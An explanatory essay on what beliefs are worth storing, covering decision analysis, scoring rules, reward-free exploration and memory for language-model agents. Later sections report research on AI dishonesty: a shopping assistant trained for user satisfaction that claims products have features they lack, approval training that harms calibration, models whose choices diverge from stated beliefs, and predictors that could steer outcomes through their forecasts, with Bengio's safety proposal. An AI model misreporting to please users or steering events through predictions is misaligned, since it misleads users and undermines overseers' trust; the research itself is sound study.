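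A blocked fuel line stops an orchard heater. In diagnosis, the blocked line is a hypothesis and the cold heater is a finding, while in maintenance planning the blocked line is a fault to prevent. Someone using KADS would store the fact once and write a new mapping for each task. Its designers accepted that the task influences which facts are worth recording, but they thought this influence was limited enough that much of the knowledge could be reused.

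Researchers who design *ontologies* tried to reduce the influence further. An ontology is a shared vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a subject and how they are related. In the 1990s Tom Gruber proposed that designers should avoid choices made only for the convenience of one program, and should commit an ontology's users to as little as possible beyond what they need to share knowledge. An engineer who records a pipe's length as just 12 has assumed that every program uses the same unit. If she records it as 12 feet, a program that works in metres can convert it. Nicola Guarino argued in 1997 that engineers should respond to the interaction problem by taking more care rather than giving up on reuse. He thought they should aim for knowledge that serves several tasks even when they have only one in mind.

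Gruber and Guarino's advice helps more with how to state a fact than with which facts to store. For a patient, Nathwani's 36 groups of diseases would have been enough, since diseases in the same group have the same treatment and outlook, but Pathfinder distinguishes more than 60 diseases. Heckerman and Nathwani explain that experts like these finer distinctions because they help research into new treatments. The extra detail will become useful if a new treatment works for only one disease in a group. But somebody had to guess which details might matter, and each one made the network larger. Pathfinder 2 contains 74,854 probabilities, of which Nathwani had to supply 13,736.

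Methods have often been easier to reuse in new subjects than facts have. Other developers used EMYCIN, which was MYCIN's reasoning program without its medical rules, and added their own rules. Pathfinder's commercial version had about 200 users by 1992, and its makers built similar systems for breast, bone, skin and other tissues. But facts have also been reused successfully, as in the Gene Ontology. Biologists began it in 1998 as a common vocabulary for databases of fly, mouse and yeast genes, and it later became a standard tool for interpreting experiments that measure thousands of genes at once.

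The most ambitious attempt at McCarthy's general database is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Its developers found that they could not keep all of common sense consistent in one place, so they divided it into contexts, each with its own assumptions. This deals with Bar-Hillel's complaint about "at", since a word can follow different rules in different contexts. Cyc keeps its facts in a neutral logical language, so it does not need the m × n entries of a full table of responses. But its developers stopped relying on one general method of reasoning. To answer common questions faster, Cyc has more than a thousand specialised reasoning programs, many of which hold the same knowledge in a form suited to one kind of problem.

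### What language-model agents should remember

Developers now face the same choice with AI agents, in which a language model carries out a task in many steps. An agent usually starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, unless its developers give it stored notes. The notes can contain general knowledge, such as facts about a user, or instructions for a particular job.

Notes made before anyone knows the question leave things out. In 2025 Prateek Chhikara and colleagues tested Mem0, a system that extracts facts from conversations and saves them for later. On questions about long conversations, a model that reread the whole conversation answered about 73% correctly, and one that used Mem0's notes answered about 67% correctly. The notes cut the amount of text the model had to process by more than 90%. Whether that reduction justifies the lower accuracy depends on how serious a wrong answer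 would be, which isn't yet known when the system writes the notes.

Also in 2025, Siru Ouyang and colleagues compared several kinds of how-to notes. Their agents used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to carry out tasks on imitation websites, including an online shop and a discussion forum.

| What the agent keeps from earlier tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5% |
| Records of what it did | 42.1% |
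| Step-by-step routines that worked | 44.1% |
| Short general lessons | 48.8% |

ReasoningBank, the method that stores general lessons, did best. The routines didn't help on tasks across several websites at once, where a procedure learned on one site may not fit the next. This favours general knowledge, but the comparison isn't clean, because the lessons came from both failures and successes and the routines only from successes. The lessons were also advice rather than facts. "Check that the list has no further pages before you answer" is useful on many websites, but only to someone looking for something.

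No single kind of store seems to suit every task. Yuanzhe Hu, Yu Wang and Julian McAuley tested memory systems on four abilities in 2025, and none was good at all four. Systems that search a store of passages did well at looking up a particular fact. Models that read the whole text did better at learning a new task from examples and summarising a long story, because the answer was spread over many passages. All the systems were less than 10% accurate when later information contradicted earlier information and the answer depended on combining several facts.

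## What a belief is worth before any decision is in view

Notes like Mem0's take resources to write and store, even if no one ever asks about them. So does any other belief an agent forms early. Decision analysts have a strict method for working out whether a belief justifies those resources, and by that method many beliefs are worth nothing.

### The price of an answer

Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, reprint a 1966 paper in which Howard explained why Claude Shannon's theory of information can't tell a decision-maker what information is worth. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. If you are as likely to lose all your assets on the stock market as to have whale steak for supper, news of either event contains the same amount of information. Howard's measure is the difference between two expected profits:

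value of information = expected profit from deciding after learning it − expected profit from deciding now

In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. Its cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with every value equally likely. A bid of b wins with probability (2 − b)/2 and earns an average of b − 1/2 when it wins, so the best bid is 5/4. Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who can reveal either the company's cost or the lowest rival bid before the company bids.

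| What the company learns first | Expected profit | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27/96 | |
| Its own cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The company is only twice as uncertain about the rival bid as about its own cost, but knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, because the company could then bid just below its rival. Knowing its own cost exactly is worth 1/96 to the company, and an estimate can't be worth more than that, so the company should pay its accountants at most 1/96 for a better one.

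Howard's definition implies that information has no value if the decision-maker would do the same thing whatever she learned. The fruit grower has 100 units at risk and starts with a 0.15 probability of frost. The sky will be clear with probability 0.4, which would raise her probability of frost to 0.30, or cloudy with probability 0.6, which would lower it to 0.05.

| Cost–loss ratio | Expected loss without looking | Expected loss after looking | Value of looking |
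|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

A grower with a ratio of 0.5 has no reason to check the sky, even though a clear sky would double her probability of frost. Someone with nothing that frost could harm has no reason to form a belief about frost at all.

### Free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof. For each act a and each possible result k of an observation, multiply the probability of k by the expected utility of a given k, and call the product g(k, a). The expected utilities are then

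deciding now: max over a of Σ g(k, a), summed over k

deciding afterwards: Σ (max over a of g(k, a)), summed over k

An agent who decides now must pick one act for all the possible results. If she waits, she can pick a different act for each result or still pick the same one, so waiting can't be worse. Waiting is strictly better unless a single act is best after every result that might occur.

The idea is older than Good's paper. Skyrms found it in two manuscript pages that Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

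An agent who doesn't know which decision she will face can apply the theorem to each possible decision and average the results. If the evidence has any chance of changing what she does, it has positive expected value today. This answers Howard's sceptical result for free evidence, but only under several conditions.

Gathering the evidence must not interfere with the decision. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but uses it up by lighting it to check that it works. The agent must also trust herself to use the evidence properly. If a prisoner expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he sees, he would do better to keep his eyes shut.

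The third condition concerns the theory of choice. Suppose a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that an agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if she predicted that he would also take an open box containing $1,000. She is right 90% of the time. If the agent follows Jeffrey's theory, he takes only the closed box, with an expected value of $900,000. Now suppose the predictor offers him a free look inside before he chooses. Whatever he sees, he will then take both boxes, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. Looking therefore has an expected value of only 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so he refuses. This can't happen in Savage's theory, where acts aren't evidence about the state of the world.

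Skyrms also shows that the theorem doesn't depend on how the agent learns. She may even learn by thinking a problem through, provided she trusts the process. If she knew that thinking would bring her to a probability of 0.4, she would have to be willing to adopt 0.4 now.

### When the price is still unknown

Good's theorem shows that the value of early beliefs is never negative, but not how large it is. To calculate its size, suppose that a user forms her probability p before she learns her cost–loss ratio c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. She has one unit at risk and will protect it when p is at least c.

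If frost comes, she pays c when c is at most p, and loses 1 otherwise. Her average cost is

∫₀ᵖ c dc + ∫ₚ¹ 1 dc = p²/2 + 1 − p

With perfect foresight she would have protected at every ratio, for an average of ∫₀¹ c dc = 1/2. Her imperfect probability has therefore cost her

p²/2 + 1 − p − 1/2 = (1 − p)²/2

If frost doesn't come, she pays c unnecessarily whenever c is at most p. Her cost averages p²/2, whereas perfect foresight would have cost nothing. In both cases, the average excess is half the squared gap between her probability and what happened. That squared gap is the Brier score, so a measure meteorologists use for accuracy is also, up to a factor of two, an average excess cost over decisions.

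Before she knows whether it will freeze, she expects this excess to be

p × (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p) × p²/2 = p(1 − p)/2

With 100 units at risk, that is 6.4 units at her starting probability of 0.15. If she looks at the sky, it becomes 10.5 with probability 0.4 and 2.4 with probability 0.6, an average of 5.6. Looking is therefore worth 0.75 units (before rounding) to a grower who hasn't yet heard the price of fuel. Three times in four, looking will make no difference at the price she is given, but she can't know at dusk whether this will be one of those times.

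By the same calculation, someone who believes 0.30 but acts on 0.50 raises her expected loss by half the square of the difference, or 2 units per 100. Her honest probability leads to the best act at each ratio, so it is also best on average, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

### Other guesses about the future

A person who expects to make some decisions more often than others can replace the even spread of ratios with a different one. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, showed that a single method of comparing forecasters includes every proper scoring rule and every simple choice between two acts. Let m(c) be how likely the user is to face a ratio near c, multiplied by how much she expects to have at stake when she does. Her excess cost is then

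if the event happens: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) m(c) dc

if it doesn't: ∫₀ᵖ c m(c) dc

Every choice of m gives a proper scoring rule, and apart from a few degenerate cases, every proper scoring rule comes from some m. Levinstein (2017) works out which expectations produce the common rules in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*.

| m(c) | Resulting score | Decisions that get the most weight |
|---|---|---|
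| Constant | Brier | None in particular |
| 1/(c(1 − c)) | Logarithmic | Those with thresholds near 0 or 1 |
| 1/(2c² − 2c + 1)^(3/2) | Spherical | Those with thresholds near 1/2 |

No standard score for probabilities fits real life very well. Levinstein notes that a homeowner who gives a house fire a probability of 0.01 will pay far more for insurance than one who says 0.0001, so something like the logarithmic score suits small probabilities. But nobody would act differently on one in a million and one in ten million, and the logarithmic score gives that difference substantial weight too. Topics also deserve different weights, because a person is much more likely to act on a belief about rain than on one about whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd.

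These weights affect what is worth learning. In another of Levinstein's examples, a baseball fan thinks there is a 0.5 chance that her team won tonight. She can find out who pitched, which will move her probability to 0.75 or 0.25, or she can try a source that has a 20% chance of telling her the result and otherwise tells her nothing. Learning who pitched gives a better expected Brier score (0.1875 against 0.2), while trying the other source gives a better expected logarithmic score (0.55 against 0.56), with lower being better on both. If she will need near-certainty before she acts, she should try the source that might tell her the result. Some choices don't depend on the weights, as Blackwell's theorem would suggest. For example, a properly run poll of 5,000 voters is better than a similar poll of 50 for every purpose.

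In 1979 the statistician José Bernardo treated reporting a probability distribution as a decision in itself, as Lacoste-Julien and colleagues later did with their reactor operator, and asked how to score the report. He wanted people to expect their best score from reporting what they actually believe, and he wanted the score to depend only on the probability they gave to the true answer. When there are more than two possible answers and the score varies smoothly, only the logarithm satisfies both conditions. The expected gain from an experiment is then exactly Shannon's measure of information. So Shannon's measure does have a place in decision theory, as the value of information to someone whose only task is to report what she believes. By this measure, the grower's look at the sky provides 0.085 bits, whatever her crop is worth. Bernardo's approach also supplies a loss for pure research,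 where Fisher thought any such figure would be a pretence.

### Accuracy as an end in itself

Many philosophers think accurate beliefs are valuable whether or not anyone will use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a theory with the structure of decision theory, but with states of belief in place of acts and purely epistemic value in place of ordinary utility. If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −2, then two beliefs that can't both be true are together worth at most 1 − 2 = −1. Suspending judgment on both is worth 0, which is better in every case. Nothing in this argument concerns what a person might do with the beliefs.

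Similar arguments for degrees of belief need a proper scoring rule, a requirement that is hard to justify by accuracy alone. Levinstein describes an urn from which someone will draw a red, green or blue ball with equal probability. A natural measure of inaccuracy adds up the gaps between each credence and the truth. A person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour has an inaccuracy of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. A person with a credence of 0 in all three has an inaccuracy of only 1, although she is certain the ball will be none of the possible colours.

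Joyce maintains that the limits on acceptable measures rest on purely epistemic arguments that don't depend on anyone's preferences. *Epistemic Decision Theory’s Reckoning* criticises this position as part of a wider "epistemic puritanism". Levinstein can explain the limits more simply. An improper measure, such as the sum of the gaps, is not an average over any set of decisions, so a practical person has no reason to use it. He allows that a purely epistemic explanation may still be found.

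Even on the purely epistemic view, something has to determine which questions deserve attention. The encyclopedia suggests that a true belief about fundamental physics might count for ten times as much as one about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park. The factor of ten presumably comes from what people care about, though that may be understanding the universe rather than any practical result.

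People and animals sometimes want information they can't use. In 2009 Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let macaques choose between two targets before receiving a random amount of water. One target led to a signal that revealed the amount in advance, and the other led to a signal that revealed nothing about it. The monkeys came to prefer the informative target, although their choice had no effect on how much water they got.

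Marco Vasconcelos, Tiago Monteiro and Alex Kacelnik reported in 2015 that starlings even chose an option with a lower chance of food if it signalled straight away whether food was coming. The birds lost this preference when the signal came only just before the food was due. A starling that values accuracy for its own sake should care less about the timing. The researchers calculated that the birds' preference would get them the most food if they could act on the information, as a predator does when it gives up a chase after seeing that its prey has escaped. Evolution may have given starlings a taste for information because information is usually useful. If so, they resemble Levinstein's agent, who values a belief by the decisions it typically serves.

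### Learning a maze before there is food in it

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every day, and another found none until day 11. On day 12 the second group did as well as the first, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout before they had a reason to use it, an effect psychologists call latent learning.

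The rats gave up nothing to learn the maze, since the experimenters put them in it anyway. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much exploration an artificial agent needs to gain such knowledge. The agent first explores an environment without rewards and records where its actions lead. It then receives a reward function, which may be chosen to make the task as hard as possible, and has to find a nearly optimal policy from its records alone.

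Their method finds ways of reaching each state, follows these at random to collect data, estimates the transition probabilities, and plans with the estimates once the reward arrives. It neglects states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, because they can't add much to any reward. With S states, A acts and a permitted error of ε, the amount of exploration needed is roughly

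SA/ε² if the agent knows the reward in advance

S²A/ε² if it must be ready for any reward

ignoring constants, logarithms and the length of each episode. Jin and colleagues proved that no method can do much better in the second case. An agent that knows its reward can concentrate on the transitions that lead to it, and needs only the average value of the states an act may lead to. To get that average right for every possible reward, it has to learn the probabilities of all S next states.

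In an environment with 20 states, preparing for every possible goal therefore takes about 20 times as much data as preparing for one. But the agent can reuse that data for any number of goals, so with more than about 20 goals it needs less data in total than an agent that explores afresh for each. A partial guess about the future greatly reduces the data needed. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a result in which, if the agent knows that the reward will be one of N candidates, the extra data grow only with log N. For 1,000 candidates that is a factor of about 7, however many states there are.

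The penalty also depends on the environment's structure. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, study environments where the transition probabilities and rewards are weighted sums of d known features, so an agent can generalise from states it has visited to similar ones it hasn't. If we again ignore episode length, the amount of data needed grows as d²/ε² whether or not the agent knows the reward in advance. In the worst case, even an agent with a single known goal has to explore the whole environment.

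### Thinking before the question arrives

An agent can also prepare by reasoning about evidence it already has. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had language models study a text while nobody was waiting for an answer and write down inferences that might be useful later. The models then used these notes to answer questions.

The tests used mathematics problems split into background and a question that comes later. In one problem, the background is a game in which two players take turns removing either 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. A model given only the rules can work out that the second player wins when the stack size leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5, which would also help with many other questions about the game.

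Models with notes reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the work after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on school problems and 18% on competition problems. To compare total costs, Lin and colleagues assumed that text generated while a user waits costs ten times as much as text generated in idle time. With ten questions about each text, preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5. The benefit was smaller with fewer questions. Under the same assumption, a model that writes 20,000 words of notes and saves 400 words on each answer breaks even at the fifth question.

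The notes also helped most when the question was predictable, which Lin and colleagues measured by having another language model estimate how probable each question was given the background. When the models answering the school problems could write at length after seeing the question, those without notes did slightly better. Lin and colleagues suspect that irrelevant material in the notes distracted the others. The results were similar in a more realistic test, where an agent added features to existing software. Preparation cut the later work by about a third when the agent had little time to answer, but an unprepared agent did better when it had plenty.

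### Storage, staleness and choice

Good's theorem assumes that evidence is free, but even free evidence takes up memory. The agent in Wentworth's theorem has limited memory, so it keeps only the distinctions that might matter in some future game. Language models, too, can attend to only so much text at once. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) tests a model that goes over a text several times before dropping it, and stores the results in a set of quickly adjustable weights. The more passes the model made, the better it could later reason about the dropped text. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) trains a system that works between tasks to consolidate the memories an agent has accumulated over many sessions.

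Stored beliefs also go out of date. *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, a dissertation from Howard's programme at Stanford, studies how the value of information to a decision-maker falls and recovers over time. Suppose a grower has no idea whether an irrigation valve is stuck, so her probability is 0.5, and then she checks it. Each day the valve has a 10% chance of switching between stuck and working. She has 100 units at risk and doesn't yet know the price of protecting them, with every price equally likely.

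| Days since the check | Probability that the valve is as she found it | Value of the check if she allows for its age | Value if she treats it as current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.5 | −7.3 |

After a week her information is still right more often than not, but it has lost 96% of its value. If she forgets how old it is, she would have been better off never checking. A store of beliefs therefore needs to record dates and roughly how fast each kind of fact changes, which takes more space.

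The hardest burden to avoid is choosing what to find out. An agent could investigate endless questions, and any ranking of them relies on a guess about which decisions are coming. *Anticipate and Learn* (2026) makes this guess explicit for language-model agents. After each conversation, the agent predicts what the user may need next. It scores each possible need by how relevant it is to the user, how much the agent has yet to learn about it, how much an answer would add to what is already in memory, and how timely it would be. The agent then uses its idle time to work on the needs with the best scores. The overall objective is the expected benefit to the user, minus penalties for interruptions, computing use and the risk of made-up facts.

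Such a guess can be rough and still be useful, as Pathfinder's crude utility table was for choosing what to examine next.

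## Whether predictions stay honest in a system that has goals

An agent can let its goals decide which questions it investigates and still answer them from the evidence alone. In practice, people and machines with goals often give answers biased towards what they want. Sometimes the bias affects only what they report, not what they believe. A forecaster who believes a probability is 0.3 but announces 0.5 can still use 0.3 when making decisions about her own orchard, but she can't if she has convinced herself that it is 0.5.

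### Rain that didn't come

Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 of the American broadcaster's forecasts, covering 42 places over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts averaged 23%, but rain fell in 18% of the periods they covered. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were fairly accurate.

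Someone with a cost–loss ratio of 0.1 who believed the "20%" would therefore pay for protection that wasn't worth its cost.

Bickel and Kim suggest that the pattern may have come from the way the forecasts were produced. Forecasters set the probabilities indirectly, by changing a description, such as "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any probability below 30% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated all dry forecasts as nearly the same. The channel may instead have been pleasing its customers, who mind unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine, but Bickel and Kim didn't study motives.

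The channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance. Eight days ahead, it gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times. Human forecasters rarely intervened that far ahead, so these numbers came mostly from computers. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim later attributed the channel's performance to its "forecasting policies and tools".

In his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, Nate Silver reported that the channel admitted to deliberately overstating small chances of rain, because customers blame a forecaster more for unexpected rain than for an unexpected dry day. The two explanations are compatible, since a company has little reason to fix a tool whose errors its customers prefer. Either way, the error was in the published number, and the forecasters may have had a more accurate estimate.

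### Beliefs that people want to hold

People also distort their beliefs. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) reviews evidence that people hold some beliefs partly because those beliefs are pleasant or useful. Good's proof that free evidence never hurts assumes that a belief matters only through the choices it leads to. That assumption fails for someone who would live in dread after bad news, and who therefore has a reason to avoid it. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free and accurate test.

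A false belief can also make up for weak self-control. Suppose revising today takes a student 3 units of effort and has a probability p of gaining her 10 units of benefit next month. Last week she thought revising worthwhile if 10p was more than 3. Today she gives next month's benefit only half its weight, so she will revise only if 5p is more than 3, which means p must be above 0.6. If the evidence supports 0.5, an honest student will watch television and miss an expected net gain of 2. A student who has persuaded herself that p is 0.7 will revise. But if the evidence supports only 0.2, believing 0.7 will lead her to revise at an expected net loss of 1.

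Bénabou and Tirole describe several experiments in which people treated good and bad news differently:

- Participants estimated how their IQ ranked in a group, then learned whether they had beaten randomly chosen members. They came close to following Bayes' rule after good news but moved too little after bad news. Those who had done badly would pay to avoid learning their true rank.
- Students who had underestimated average earnings by $1,000 raised their forecast of their own earnings by $347. Those who had overestimated by the same amount lowered theirs by only $159.
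- Two months after an IQ test, researchers showed participants some questions that hadn't been on it. 56% "remembered" answering them correctly, and 9% "remembered" answering them wrongly.

In another experiment, pairs of participants read the same file about a traffic accident, negotiated a settlement as advocates for the two sides, and earned money for accurately predicting the judge's decision. Pairs who learned their sides before reading the file made very different predictions, and their negotiations often broke down. Pairs who learned their sides afterwards disagreed much less. If participants had only been exaggerating to bargain, the order shouldn't have mattered so much. Knowing their side seems to have distorted how they read the evidence, which is a good reason to study the evidence before learning which conclusion one will want.

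Intelligence does little to prevent self-serving errors. In some studies, people who scored highest on tests of reasoning made fewer of these errors on neutral questions but more on questions about politically charged topics, such as gun control.

Wishful thinking can also spread through an organisation. If colleagues ignore warnings about a risky project, they make its failure worse for everyone involved, so each person has more reason not to face the warnings. Bénabou and Tirole call this "Mutually Assured Delusion". They quote investigators who found that NASA's managers had reinterpreted signs of trouble with the space shuttle as acceptable.

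### Language models trained to please

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, and usually score it with the logarithmic rule, which rewards honest probabilities. They then train it to give answers that people rate highly, or that a program marks as correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage, but that training on human ratings harms their calibration even when it makes them more accurate. Most tests also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

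In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues tested a shopping assistant before and after training it for user satisfaction. A customer wanted a product with a particular feature, and the researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest product.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
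| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Liang and colleagues tested whether the training had changed the assistant's beliefs or only its claims. They asked it multiple-choice questions, measured the probability it gave to each answer, and compared these probabilities with what it told customers. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the two. A consistent liar scores near 0 because his claims still depend on his beliefs, while someone who ignores the truth scores near 1. They concluded that the training had mostly made the assistant stop reporting the truth, and had not confused it about what the truth was.

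The test used small models that are now old, and a multiple-choice probability is itself an output that training can change. But other evidence also suggests that training for approval affects reports more than beliefs. Despite its title, *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training a model to agree with users raised its calibration error by only 0.006, which could easily be chance.

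Training for correct answers causes a different problem. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained one model to answer questions using several paragraphs of text, with a reward only for being right. They trained another with a reward that also depended on its stated confidence q:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (q − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

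| Training | Gap on the trained task | Gap on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and honest confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The reward for correctness made confidence more accurate on the trained task, where the model got more answers right, but less accurate elsewhere. The combined reward made confidence more accurate in both cases, with almost no drop in correct answers on the trained task.

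The combined reward has to be designed carefully. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model says so, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The average reward rises with p, the chance that the answer is right, so the model earns the most by giving its best answer and stating its honest confidence. If the logarithmic score replaced the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which would earn 0.

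Training can also improve a model's stated confidence without adding much knowledge. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training cut a model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. The paper suggests that the model already contained the information and learned to report it. However, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after such training, stated confidences cluster on the same few values for right and wrong answers. They would therefore give little help to a user with an unusual cost–loss ratio.

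### Whether models act on their stated probabilities

A model's stated probability is a less useful guide to its behaviour if the model doesn't act on it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test for this. If a model's choices help predict the truth even after we account for its stated probability, the choices must draw on information that the stated probability leaves out.

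*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a procedure much like a weather bureau's. It asks the model for the probability in a separate conversation that mentions no actions or payoffs, repeats the question five times and averages the answers. It then presents decisions with a known cost–loss ratio, such as whether to pay 100 to avoid a loss of 400, and rewords the same choice as buying insurance or placing a bet.

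In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), weaker models changed their thresholds when researchers put the same decision in different words. The strongest models mostly didn't, and their choices came closer to fitting their stated probabilities. Even so, the paper cautions that a model may not decide by first producing that probability and then applying a rule to it.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

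If goals distort predictions, one remedy is to build a predictor without goals. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and predict events without preferring any outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that such a system would be safe. The paper counts a predictor as honest, even if mistaken, when its answers depend on its prior, its data and its class of models, and not on what the answers will cause.

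One proposal starts by relabelling the training data. Where a website states that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the data would record only that the Flat Earth Society said so in 2025. The predictor would then treat a text in which someone wants power as evidence about the writer instead of something to imitate. It must also estimate the probability that each claim is true, so that it learns more than what people tend to say.

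The predictor's target is the posterior given a fixed set of data, and its training error is zero only when all its answers match that posterior. Developers may not reward, adjust or select a predictor because of what happened after people read its answers. This rules out the common practice of keeping whichever version of a program has the best record in use. A regulator that did this might favour a version whose gloomy forecasts caused bank runs and so came true. Bengio and colleagues would allow the outcomes into the data for a later predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

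A separate program filters the predictor's answers. It uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. People choose the harm and the limit, so the values are in a part of the system that they can inspect.

Bengio and colleagues also define indifference to consequences as a mathematical symmetry. Swapping futures that the prior treats as equally probable should not change how the training works. They illustrate this with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of going up equals whatever probability the predictor announces, provided it is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the number towards +5 without making a false forecast. A predictor with the symmetry can't do this, because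 any pull towards +5 on one side requires an equal pull towards −5 on the other. It could still steer towards 0, because the symmetry leaves 0 unchanged.

The training only has to treat such futures alike, and a predictor might still acquire a harmful bias by accident. The main theorem limits how likely this is:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by their training error, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, while a predictor wrongly approves every turn. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

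The theorem doesn't assume independence, and mistakes in a trained network often have a common cause. If a predictor wrongly learned that flattery is harmless, that one error might lead it to approve all 10,000 turns, and the share would then be closer to 1%. According to its appendix, the paper's estimate can collapse if harmful errors barely affect the training error.

The theorem follows in a few lines once we assume a limit on C. In practice nobody can calculate C or R, and although experiments could show that R is large, they couldn't prove that it is small. Bengio and colleagues also leave several matters outside their argument:

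- people who misuse an honest predictor
- harm from honest mistakes, or from data that someone has chosen in order to cause harm
- whether the data contain enough information to recognise a danger
- agents that use the predictor as a component, and several predictors that interact

In the paper, Bengio and colleagues address the objection that accuracy is itself a goal, and that a capable system might seek power to achieve it. They reply that the training data are fixed, so training never rewards a predictor for making the world easier to predict. Another objection is that the predictor's answers might not reflect what it has learned internally. They propose having the predictor write out the claims behind a prediction and give each one a probability that affects the result, but they accept that this solves only part of the problem. On moral questions, they promise only an accurate record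 of who said what.

In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that systems which choose their own actions will outperform those that only answer questions, partly because they can choose what to observe and compute. If so, users of any such predictor would have a reason to turn it into an agent. Bengio and colleagues expect some people to do this by adding code that supplies the goals, but their theorem doesn't show that the resulting agent would be safe.

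### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An honest predictor can still have to choose between futures when its forecast affects the outcome. Suppose that forecasting a bank run with probability below 0.5 reassures depositors and makes the true probability 0.1, while a forecast of 0.5 or more alarms them and makes it 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would then both be accurate, with the same expected Brier score of 0.09. Accuracy is therefore no reason to pick one over the other, though nearly everyone would prefer to avoid the run.

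A small change to the example gives the more harmful forecast the better score. If reassured depositors still had a 0.2 chance of causing a run, an honest forecast of 0.2 would have an expected score of 0.16, while a forecast of 0.9 would still have one of 0.09. Since lower scores are better, a forecaster who cared only about her score would forecast 0.9 and probably cause a run.

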